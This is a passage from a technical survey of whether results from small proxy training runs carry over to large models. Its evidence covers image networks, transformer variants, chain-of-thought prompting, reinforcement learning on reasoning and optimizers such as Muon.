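Work on repeated data found the opposite. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found that layer dropping, a related technique that skips whole layers at random, prevents memorisation when a model makes several passes over its data. The researchers who proposed layer dropping had used 186 passes. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had suggested setting dropout to zero for the first pass and raising it as the data repeats.

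A proxy run on fresh text would therefore correctly show that dropout hurts, since the harm already appeared at 160 million parameters. In a run of the same size that repeated a small dataset many times, dropout could help, which would mislead a judge about large models. Liu and colleagues did not have the resources to measure how the harm changes with scale, but they expected it to persist in similar settings.

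### Scaling rules from short runs

Researchers have also used small runs to choose how to enlarge a network. EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks from 2019, uses a rule to increase depth (the number of layers), width (the number of filters per layer) and image resolution together. The rule came from a search around the smallest model in the family.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of rule in *Revisiting ResNets* by training ResNets of 101 to 400 layers, at several widths and four resolutions, for 10, 100 and 350 passes over ImageNet. In the 10-pass runs, widening the network was the best way to trade speed for accuracy. In the 350-pass runs, adding layers was better by a large margin. At 100 passes, the better choice depended on the resolution. A developer who ran only the short experiments would have widened the network when adding layers was better for long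 training.

Bello and colleagues again attribute this to memorisation. Widening a ResNet adds more parameters than deepening it, and a wide network overfits in long runs on a fixed dataset. They noted that other teams had chosen to widen their networks when making about 40 passes over 300 million images, which agrees with the result of the short runs. The 10-pass runs were a poor guide to long training on ImageNet but a reasonable guide to training on a much larger dataset. Their usefulness depended on whether they matched the target run in how often they repeated the data.

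They also found that raising the resolution above about 320 by 320 pixels brought diminishing returns, while EfficientNet's rule led to images of 600 by 600. With new scaling rules and better training methods, their ResNets ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets at similar accuracy. Lowering the resolution improved the EfficientNets too.

Bello and colleagues raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.0 to 83.4 percent, and better training methods alone accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points. The order of the changes also mattered. Adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but then reducing weight decay raised it by 1.5, because the two techniques together had restricted the model too much. Comparing a new architecture with modern training to an old one with its original training can easily make gains from training look like gains from architecture.

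### Stronger convolutional networks at scale

By early 2021 there were signs that the ResNets in the original comparison had been too weak. Bello and colleagues cited ImageNet scores of 88.6 percent for the vision transformer and 89.2 percent for NFNets, a newer family of purely convolutional networks, both after training on very large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size after training on the full ImageNet collection. However, Swin Transformers have their own inductive bias, because they restrict attention to local windows, so this did not test convolution against the plain vision transformer.

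Smith, Brock and colleagues made the most direct challenge in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They argued that many comparisons had used weak convolutional baselines, usually the original ResNet, and that the strongest vision transformers had also received far more compute. They trained NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images with budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPU core-hours, leaving the architecture unchanged and tuning only simple settings such as the learning rate. The loss fell in a straight line against compute on logarithmic scales, with no sign that convolution was reaching a limit.

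In the table, Smith and colleagues compare their best NFNet with the scores other researchers had reported for vision transformers. They estimated the transformers' compute on the same type of chip.

| Model | Design | Estimated TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
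| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet to 90.4 percent. At comparable compute, the one-point deficit of 2020 had disappeared.

This comparison is less controlled than Dosovitskiy and colleagues' own, because the transformers had trained on a 3-billion-image version of the dataset and their scores came from earlier papers. NFNets also suit TPU-v4 chips better than other hardware. All four models scored about 90 percent, and differences of a few tenths of a point on one test may not show how the designs compare on harder tasks. Still, the result undercuts any claim that convolution must fall behind once there is enough data. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model, and presented this as support for Sutton's bitter lesson.

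Mixtures of the two designs also did better at scale than the 2020 hybrids suggested. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 88.56 percent accuracy using the full ImageNet collection. That matched the largest vision transformer of 2020, which was 2.3 times bigger and had trained on 23 times more images. A larger CoAtNet, trained on JFT-300M with resources similar to those of an NFNet, beat the NFNet with 89.77 percent. Convolution could still help at 300 million images when researchers combined it better with attention.

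### Reversal, narrowing or tuning

Recent papers disagree about how convolutional networks and vision transformers compare. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) restates the common view that convolutional networks do better with limited data and transformers usually do better with enough. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) points out that ResNets with modern training procedures reach similar accuracy.

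New experiments add evidence for both architectures. *nnFoundation* (2026) trained networks on three-dimensional medical scans, starting with 630,000. Larger transformers performed substantially better, but larger convolutional networks brought no consistent benefit. The team released a large transformer and a small convolutional network because convolution did better on local tasks and attention did better on global ones. *ConvCue* (2026) added convolutional features to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that process images and text. Performance improved at each size, though not on every benchmark, and control models given the same extra training without convolution did not show the same gains.

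*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) added information about the layout of images to vision transformers. The gain was marginal for mid-sized models trained from scratch on ImageNet, but substantial for models with hundreds of millions of parameters fine-tuned on little data. A large model can still benefit from a built-in assumption if its training data is scarce.

The 2020 reversal was real for the models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared, but better tuning shrinks the gap on both small and large datasets. The augmentation that Steiner and colleagues used raised the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter transformer trained only on ImageNet from 77.9 to 81.6 percent. That gain is about as large as the transformer's original deficit, although better training would help ResNets too. On large datasets, NFNets removed the transformer's lead. The evidence therefore fits a narrowing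 gap better than a reversal. Convolution has a clear advantage when data is scarce, and that advantage shrinks towards zero as data grows, but well-tuned convolutional networks don't clearly become worse than transformers. The medical results are the main reason to leave the question open.

A judge trained on ImageNet-sized runs would have overrated convolution, but it would not necessarily have chosen a worse model for billions of images. Favouring the older ResNets would have been a bigger mistake, because they needed two to four times the compute of a transformer to reach the same accuracy. The judge would also have learned to add regularization everywhere, which Steiner and colleagues found almost always harmful on ImageNet-21k. Developers could avoid much of the regularization error without larger models by giving their proxy runs enough fresh data.

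## Language models: designs that change places with size

In the image experiments, the ranking of designs changed mainly because some models had too few images to learn from. Language models are usually trained on new text throughout, so if their designs also change places as the models grow, the cause is probably something other than a shortage of data.

### Ten designs at up to five sizes

Tay and colleagues compared the standard transformer with about ten alternative designs by training more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Most designs came in five sizes, labelled tiny, small, base, large and XL. Every model trained for 524,288 steps on the same web text, so the larger models saw no more text than the smaller ones. The training recipe was close to that of T5, an earlier standard transformer.

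Some alternatives changed only a small part of the transformer. Gated linear units let one set of signals control how much of another passes through a layer, and a mixture of softmaxes combines several predictions of the next token. Others changed more of it. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, mixes attention with convolution. Lightweight convolution replaces attention with filters over nearby words, assuming that nearby words matter most, much as convolutional networks do with pixels. The table shows each design's loss per token on held-out text.

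| Size (parameters of the standard model) | Standard transformer | Gated linear units | Mixture of softmaxes | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Small (60 million) | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Base (223 million) | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| Large (738 million) | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
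| XL (2.9 billion) | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.75 |

The Evolved Transformer led at the smallest size and fell behind as models grew. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests taken after fine-tuning, it was 0.9 points ahead of the standard transformer at the small size and 3.2 points behind at XL. Its early lead in pretraining loss is doubtful, because the tiny version used 8 percent more compute than the tiny standard model. On the standard transformer's curve, that much extra compute lowers the loss by about 0.03, which is more than the lead of 0.02. Its deficit at XL is more convincing, because it did worse there despite using about 12 percent more compute.

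Lightweight convolution was 0.03 behind the standard transformer at the tiny size and 0.26 behind at XL. The gap widened, as the scale-bias argument predicts for a design with a built-in assumption about neighbouring tokens. But the design was already behind in the smallest run, so a judge trained on tiny models would have had no reason to recommend it.

The published losses also give a rough test of how well a ranking from tiny models holds at the large size. Eight alternatives appear at both sizes, excluding the mixture-of-experts design, whose "tiny" version had 174 million parameters. The rank correlation between their losses at the two sizes is about 0.76. Gated linear units and the mixture of softmaxes were the best two at both sizes. Convolutional designs fell furthest in rank, while the Universal Transformer, which reuses its parameters across layers, rose from seventh to fourth.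 This is weak evidence, because there were only eight designs and compute was unequal, but it suggests that a judge trained on tiny models would have picked the best designs and made its worst mistakes about convolution.

A design with a low slope does not always lose its lead as it scales. The mixture of softmaxes beat the standard transformer at every size, yet its slope was 0.43 against 0.54, partly because it started ahead. (Its XL version is listed with 75 percent more compute, so its lead at that size might disappear at equal compute.) A single bad model can also lower a slope. The mixture-of-experts design had a slope of only 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled its largest version badly. Across the other four versions, the loss fell by about 0.50 for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the standard transformer's figure. Developers have since built many of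 their largest models with mixture-of-experts layers, so a judge that took the published slope at face value would have wrongly learned that the design scales poorly.

Tay and colleagues concluded that new inductive biases can be "quite risky" to scale, and suggested that this may be why the leading language models of the time used fairly plain transformers. They advised particular caution before an expensive training run with a design that drastically changes attention. They thought that inductive biases suited to low compute would be good enough for people who only need small models.

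Their results also suggest that pretraining loss can be a misleading reward. The MLP-mixer, the attention-free design from the image experiments, reached a loss of 1.61 at XL, the same as the large standard transformer. After fine-tuning, the standard model scored 86.4 on GLUE, another set of language tests, and the mixer scored 57.3. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, and their tests of two closely related transformers agree with this. The mixer's result suggests that the assumption can fail for designs that differ more from the transformer.

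### Which advances depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much of the past decade's progress would also have helped small models. An earlier analysis of published models had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. They wrote this gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that it could differ between small and large runs. The new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the loss the old one reaches with C.

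The first experiments were ablations, which swap out one component at a time. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function called SwiGLU gave a gain of 1.17 times, rotary position codes (which mark word order by rotating the model's internal vectors) gave 1.44 times, and moving the normalization layers gave 1.87 times. Different learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5 percent.

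These gains did not multiply. The separate ablations implied that reverting four components to roughly their 2017 form would make the model worse by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For all the changes since the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. A judge rewarded for separate proxy gains would therefore overestimate the gain from combining them, even in a model no larger than the proxy.

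Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted

L − 1.9 = A·C^α

where L is the loss, C is compute and 1.9 is the estimated floor. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster. It was −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the version with the four older components and −0.067 for the LSTM. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much.

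The LSTM never led the transformer in the measured range, so the two designs did not change places. If the two fitted curves are extended to lower compute, they cross at about 10^13 operations. That is roughly a thousand times below the smallest compute used in the fit, and neither design would have learned much there. A judge trained on these small models would have correctly preferred the transformer but greatly underestimated its value. By contrast, the combined gain from the four newer transformer components hardly changed with compute, so a small run would have given a fair estimate of it.

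The second advance that depended on scale was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing the number of parameters much faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate. Developers who followed the 2020 rule trained large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the 2020 error partly to the small models used in the experiments, and also to how the 2020 team counted parameters and to its fixed warm-up period for the learning rate.

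Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute this mistake wastes, taking the 2022 rule as correct. At about 10^19 operations, the two rules are within 1 percent of each other in efficiency. At 2.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly the compute of Lin and colleagues' 486-million-parameter proxy run, the 2022 rule saves about 5 percent. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of a notable model in 2023, it is 3.7 times more efficient. A proxy run of the size now used to train judges would have shown almost no benefit from this correction, one of the more valuable of the period.

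In an extrapolation to the 2023 budget, moving from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the corrected rule gives 3.7-fold and everything else gives about 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, the two advances that depend on scale, transformers and the corrected rule, make up 88 percent of it.

Those totals are extrapolated a long way from very small models. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the fit fixed at 10^16 operations, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also left out data selection, where rankings can also change with model size. In a 2025 survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty cite work in which high-quality text such as Wikipedia helped small models but lost its advantage in larger ones, which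 did better with varied web text.

### Where to put the normalization layers

In a transformer, each operation F (attention, or the small network that follows it) adds its result to its input. Designers can place the normalization layer after that addition or before the operation:

post-normalization: new x = Norm(x + F(x))

pre-normalization: new x = x + F(Norm(x))

With pre-normalization, the original signal can pass through the whole network without being rescaled at every step. The first transformer, in 2017, used post-normalization, which needed careful tuning to train reliably. Baevski and Auli switched to pre-normalization in 2018. A 2019 study favoured pre-normalization in most settings but found post-normalization better for machine translation with plentiful data. Xiong and colleagues largely settled the question in 2020 by showing mathematically that pre-normalization improves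 the training signal at the start of a run. Its advantage is greatest in deep models, which made it expensive to demonstrate.

Lourie and colleagues used this history to test whether researchers could have found the answer using small models. In their broader study, they trained models of seven sizes, each about double the last. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used those with 67 and 134 million to make decisions about their method, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for a final test. At every size they tried random settings, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of warm-up, and recorded the best loss. With the most thorough tuning, the scaling laws' typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, roughly half the size of a 0.010 gain.

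To compare pre- and post-normalization, they fitted the law at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. They tried 128 random combinations of settings for pre-normalization at each size. Post-normalization was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest.

Pre-normalization was better over the whole measured range. Its scaling law predicted the larger models very well, while the law for post-normalization predicted them only reasonably well. As the models grew, good settings became much more common for pre-normalization but only slightly more common for post-normalization, where many combinations still ended at a clearly worse loss. Lourie and colleagues argued that a design whose good settings are hard to find is worse in practice, even if its best possible loss is lower.

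This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, who found a gain for pre-normalization at 3.6 million parameters, so a judge trained on proxy runs would have learned the right preference here. It is less clear from this comparison whether the gain grows with size. The search tried a quarter as many combinations for post-normalization at 134 million parameters as at 34 million, although post-normalization's sensitivity had barely fallen, so part of any widening gap could come from the smaller search.

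### How unequal tuning can look like scale bias

Because small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, tuning can produce a false pattern across sizes. Lourie and colleagues describe the difficulty of tuning a model with a number γ, the effective number of settings. It counts the independent directions in which a change of settings raises the loss near the best point. Leaving aside random variation between runs, if a researcher tries M random combinations, the best one is expected to miss the best possible loss by an amount that shrinks roughly as

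M^(−2/γ)

Each additional effective setting greatly increases the number of combinations needed to get close to the best loss. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 100 combinations with two effective settings (γ = 2) come as close as 14 with γ = 1 or 858 with γ = 3. In their transformers, γ fell towards 1 as the number of parameters grew.

An invented example shows how this affects a proxy gain. Suppose designs A and B have the same best loss at every size, and random settings land at most 0.5 bits per character above it. In a small model, A has two effective settings and B has three, while in a large model both have one. If a researcher tries eight combinations for each design, A will appear to lead by about 0.05 bits per character in the small model, and neither will lead in the large one. The researcher would conclude that A helps small models but not large ones.

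Trying more than the original eight combinations would remove A's false lead without larger models, but repeating those eight with new random seeds would not. With 256 combinations for each design, A's apparent lead in the small model falls to about 0.009. A judge rewarded after eight trials would learn to favour designs that are easy to tune. That preference has some value because tuning takes compute, but it becomes less useful as models grow and become less sensitive to tuning.

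The weak baselines that Xiao warned about can produce the same pattern. If a researcher carefully tunes a new idea but not the baseline, the proxy gain includes the effect of tuning. That part of the gain disappears in a larger model that is less sensitive to tuning, so the idea appears to fail at scale.

Both of the earlier language-model comparisons are open to this objection. Tay and colleagues used one shared recipe, close to one that suited the standard transformer, and described no separate tuning for the other designs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes with 5 percent of the usual training text. Eight values per size is far fewer than the 256 combinations of settings that Lourie and colleagues needed for an accurate law at similar sizes.

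Poor tuning alone probably doesn't explain why the LSTM fell further behind the transformer as size increased. If LSTMs also become easier to tune as they grow, weak settings would have hurt the smallest ones most, and the gap would have narrowed with size. But nobody has measured how the sensitivity of LSTMs to tuning changes with size, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that an extensive search at every scale might improve their results.

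### How far a fitted curve reaches

In the simplest case, the floor of the loss is known and the loss above it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. A least-squares forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured points, so the effect of errors in small runs can be calculated exactly. Lourie and colleagues show that with four sizes, each double the last, the weights for a forecast one doubling beyond the largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest to largest. An error in the largest model carries into the forecast in full, and an error in the smallest at half size with the opposite sign.

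The weights grow as the forecast extends further beyond the measured sizes. If the largest of four measured models has 34 million parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model is about 11 doublings away, and the same formula gives the largest measured model a weight of 4 and the smallest a weight of −3.5. A 1 percent error in the largest measured model's loss then becomes a 4 percent error in the forecast, and gains worth testing are often smaller than that.

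The floor also has to be estimated, which makes forecasts less certain. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the laws agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. This is why the forecast for post-normalization depended on whether the two designs shared a floor. Lourie and colleagues advise comparing the curves close to the data and using other evidence, such as whether a design is becoming easier to tune, to judge what will happen beyond that range.

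Forecasts cannot easily supply the information that small-run rewards lack. A developer could reward a judge based on the predicted loss at target scale, but errors in the small runs would dominate the reward, and the judge would learn from those errors.

### Methods that pay only in larger models

Scale bias also covers ideas that look useless in small runs but become valuable at larger scale. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that it brought gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" steps and scored lower than with ordinary prompting. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), a survey, put the threshold lower, at about 10 billion parameters.

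*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that, on two sets of mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did. A judge that had seen the method tried only on a model with a few hundred million parameters would have learned to avoid it.

However, the threshold changed over time, and by 2024 many small models benefited from reasoning steps. *Let's Argue Both Sides* (2024) found that chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved the results of 62 percent of the tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and that the benefit diminished in larger models, the reverse of the pattern two years earlier. A rule such as "reasoning steps only help large models" would have stopped being true within one generation of models.

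Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also worked only on the larger models when the Chinese company DeepSeek developed *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first tried the method on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. As their answers grew longer, the small models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason better. DeepSeek then succeeded with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and recommended that other researchers test the method on sufficiently large models.

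Within months, other teams had made reinforcement learning alone work at 7 billion parameters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists two models of that size trained without first copying a stronger model's answers. They scored 56.4 and 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version and 71.0 for its largest. These teams started from different base models, one of them built for mathematics, so the earlier failure was partly due to the starting model and the training recipe. A failed small run can mean that the idea needs a larger model or only a better small one, and the reward used to train research judgment is the same in both cases.

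One plausible reason for such thresholds is that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^16

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 56 percent for p = 0.05 and 0.16 percent for p = 0.0001. At the lower probability, nearly every group ends without a reward, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. A gradual improvement in the base model can therefore look like a sudden change in whether the method works.

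The straight-line model of gains, G(D) = a + bD, fails when a gain appears only above a threshold size. Below the threshold, both the proxy gain and the measured slope can be zero or negative, and a line fitted to results at several small sizes would then predict no gain at any size. Testing at several sizes helps only if at least one is above the threshold.

Proxy rewards make these methods easy to miss. In the experiments with pretraining changes described earlier, the reward came from the loss of a small language model at the end of pretraining, so it would not include any gain from methods applied afterwards, such as prompting or reinforcement learning on problems. When the task does allow such a method, proposing it earns no reward if it gains nothing on the small model, and the judge gradually stops suggesting it. Developers are also more likely to repeat the best small-run ideas on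 a larger model than the ones that failed, so the mistake may never show up in their records.

Chain-of-thought prompting was an easy case to correct because it needs no training, so anyone with access to a large model could try it. A pretraining change that also helped only large models would be much harder to find. Going from Lin and colleagues' 486-million-parameter model to one with 7 billion, at the same number of tokens per parameter, takes about 200 times as much compute, or over 9,000 GPU-hours per test. A developer would have to spend that compute on an idea that had not helped in any smaller run.

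## Optimizers: speed-ups measured on small models

Unlike chain-of-thought prompting, new optimizers often show big gains on small models, yet for years most developers of large models kept using an older optimizer called AdamW. Muon, a newer one, became known through a contest on a tiny language model, and developers have since used it in training runs with about 100,000 times as much compute. Several teams measured its gain at different scales along the way.

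### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text and calculates a gradient for every parameter, a number that shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The optimizer turns the gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the parameter w to

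new w = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes updates roughly the same size for parameters with small gradients and parameters with large gradients.

Researchers usually express an optimizer's advantage as a speed-up. To calculate it, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at each model size:

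L(D) = α·D^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β come from the fit. The speed-up is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the new optimizer's loss, read from the curve, divided by the number the new optimizer used. With a speed-up of 1.4, AdamW would need 40 percent more tokens. This measure ignores the time each step takes, which Wen and colleagues accepted because earlier work had cut the extra computation of the more complex optimizers to under 10 percent per step.

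### Equal tuning for eleven optimizers

Nine of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues listed were claimed to be two or three times as fast as AdamW. Many of these speed-ups were measured against the same baseline, AdamW training a model of about 100 million parameters with a learning rate copied from GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only that learning rate, AdamW became up to twice as fast.

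They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. Muon, Scion, Kron and Soap treat each layer's weights as a matrix and transform the gradients by matrix multiplication. Nesterov AdamW, Mars and Cautious reduce the noise in AdamW's updates. Lion and Adam-mini save memory, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss.

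Each optimizer went through the same tuning:

1. On six combinations of model size and training text, the researchers varied one setting at a time. They kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped.
2. They identified the settings whose best value changed with scale, such as the learning rate, and tuned only those on six more combinations.
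3. They fitted a formula to the best settings and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size found a loss only 0.003 lower.

The largest speed-up was 1.4, at 130 million parameters. Matrix-based optimizers gave about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million, and Muon and Soap gave only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size they were not clearly better than Nesterov AdamW, a small modification of AdamW. The remaining gain did not show up in ten language tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2 percent, Muon 67.0 and Nesterov AdamW 66.7.

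Wen and colleagues used 16 runs to forecast that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, but they did not train that model. Xiao put the crossing point in the wrong place, which is a reason to treat this forecast with caution.

The speed-up fell as models grew, but it rose with the amount of text per parameter. Muon was the best optimizer at up to 80 tokens per parameter, and Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. A tenfold increase in compute could therefore raise the speed-up if a developer uses it to train on more text, or lower it if they use it to train a bigger model.

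### Muon in the nanoGPT speedrun

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, presented an optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. For each matrix, Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients, M, which mathematicians can split into three parts:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of each direction. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon drops the strengths and updates the weights with O = UVᵀ, so every direction has equal strength. In practice it approximates O with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

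Muon came out of the nanoGPT speedrun. The starting recipe took 45 minutes to reach the target loss. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35. Trendshift's copy of the contest notes lists a later time of 3 minutes, and a blog post by varunneal puts the record at about 2.2 minutes.

The 3-minute recipe finished 15 times faster and needed about 14 times fewer tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion), so nearly all the speed-up came from learning more from each token.

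The contest guards against weak baselines, because a new idea has to beat the latest record. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead author, has said of optimizer research, "I only trust speedruns." But the contest tests one small scale, and its winners have moved it further from large-scale training by cutting the number of training tokens. For a model of 124 million parameters, the size Jordan and colleagues used in their own optimizer comparison, the run went from about 80 tokens per parameter to about 6. Wen and colleagues found Muon strongest when text was scarce, so the contest favours Muon, and any judge rewarded on a version of the speedrun would too.

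Early results suggested that Muon's speed-up shrinks as models grow. According to PyTorch, Muon improved training speed by 35 percent in the speedrun and by about 25 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### The changes Muon needed

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the first detailed attempt at scaling up Muon. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the original version's advantage over AdamW faded as they trained larger models on more tokens, and they traced this to two problems.

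The original version of Muon had no weight decay. Over a long run, the weights and the outputs of the layers grew until the low-precision number format could no longer represent them accurately. Liu and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount. After 24,000 steps, validation loss was 0.023 lower without weight decay than with it, but by the end it was 0.017 higher. A judge trained on shorter proxy runs would have learned to leave weight decay out, even if those runs used a model of the same size.

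The other problem was the size of the updates. For a weight matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of an entry in O is

√(1/max(A, B))

That is about 0.032 for a matrix 1,000 wide and 0.016 for one 4,000 wide, so the same learning rate moves the weights of a wide layer too little. Liu and colleagues changed the update to

new W = W − η·(0.2·O·√max(A, B) + λW)

The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape, and the factor of 0.2 matches the typical size of AdamW's updates. Muon could then use the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

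Liu and colleagues compared the corrected Muon with AdamW on five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed 52 percent of the compute to reach the same loss, a speed-up of about 1.9. Their fitted curves, with compute C in petaflop-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 operations), were

Muon: L = 2.506·C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L = 2.608·C^(−0.054)

Setting the losses equal gives a speed-up of about 2.09·C^(−0.037), which falls from 2.2 at the smallest model to 2.0 at the largest. Extrapolating to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gives about 1.5, though rounding in the published exponents alone could put it anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8. Even the results most favourable to Muon therefore suggest that its advantage shrinks slowly with scale.

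These figures are well above Wen and colleagues' 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, but the difference in loss is small. On Liu and colleagues' AdamW curve, a speed-up of 1.1 lowers the loss by about 0.5 percent and a speed-up of 1.9 by about 3.4 percent. Imperfect tuning of AdamW could account for much of that difference. Liu and colleagues searched for AdamW's best learning rate and batch size, but Wen and colleagues found that its best weight decay and warm-up also change with scale. A separate paper, *NorMuon* (2025), agrees better with the lower figure. Its results for a 1.1-billion-parameter model imply that Muon was only about a tenth more efficient than Adam, AdamW's predecessor.

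Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Its later Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip, and PyTorch reports that Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. These decisions show that the developers thought Muon was worth using, but not how much they gained from it.

### Comparisons on larger models

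The largest direct comparison comes from Nvidia. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and another with 72 billion parameters on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both, but the paper does not convert the difference into a speed-up. The table shows Muon's test scores minus AdamW's, in percentage points, for these runs and for Moonshot's comparison of Moonlight with a version trained with AdamW, after 1.2 trillion tokens.

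| Test | Moonlight, 16 billion (3 billion active) | Nvidia, 30 billion (3 billion active) | Nvidia, 72 billion (8 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +7.9 | −0.7 | +8.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +3.7 | +4.0 | −4.6 |

The scores favour Muon overall but vary too much to show a trend with size, and each column compares only a single pair of runs. The Moonlight scores come from partway through training, before the learning rate had finished falling, and Wen and colleagues warn that optimizers' rankings can change during that period. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, Muon's batch size was twice AdamW's and was increased gradually at the start, which may explain part of its gain. Muon's lower loss at this size is still evidence against the forecast that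 it would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, although the models and batch sizes were very different.

Batch size may be the main reason Muon keeps an advantage in large runs. Developers who train on thousands of GPUs want large batches because they can divide each one among more chips. Khona and colleagues used batches of 25 to 100 million tokens and found that AdamW's results got worse as batches grew, while Muon and Soap stayed stable. Mars, a variant of AdamW, beat Muon in a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, but Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of only 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. A proxy run with small batches can therefore miss an advantage that matters at target scale.

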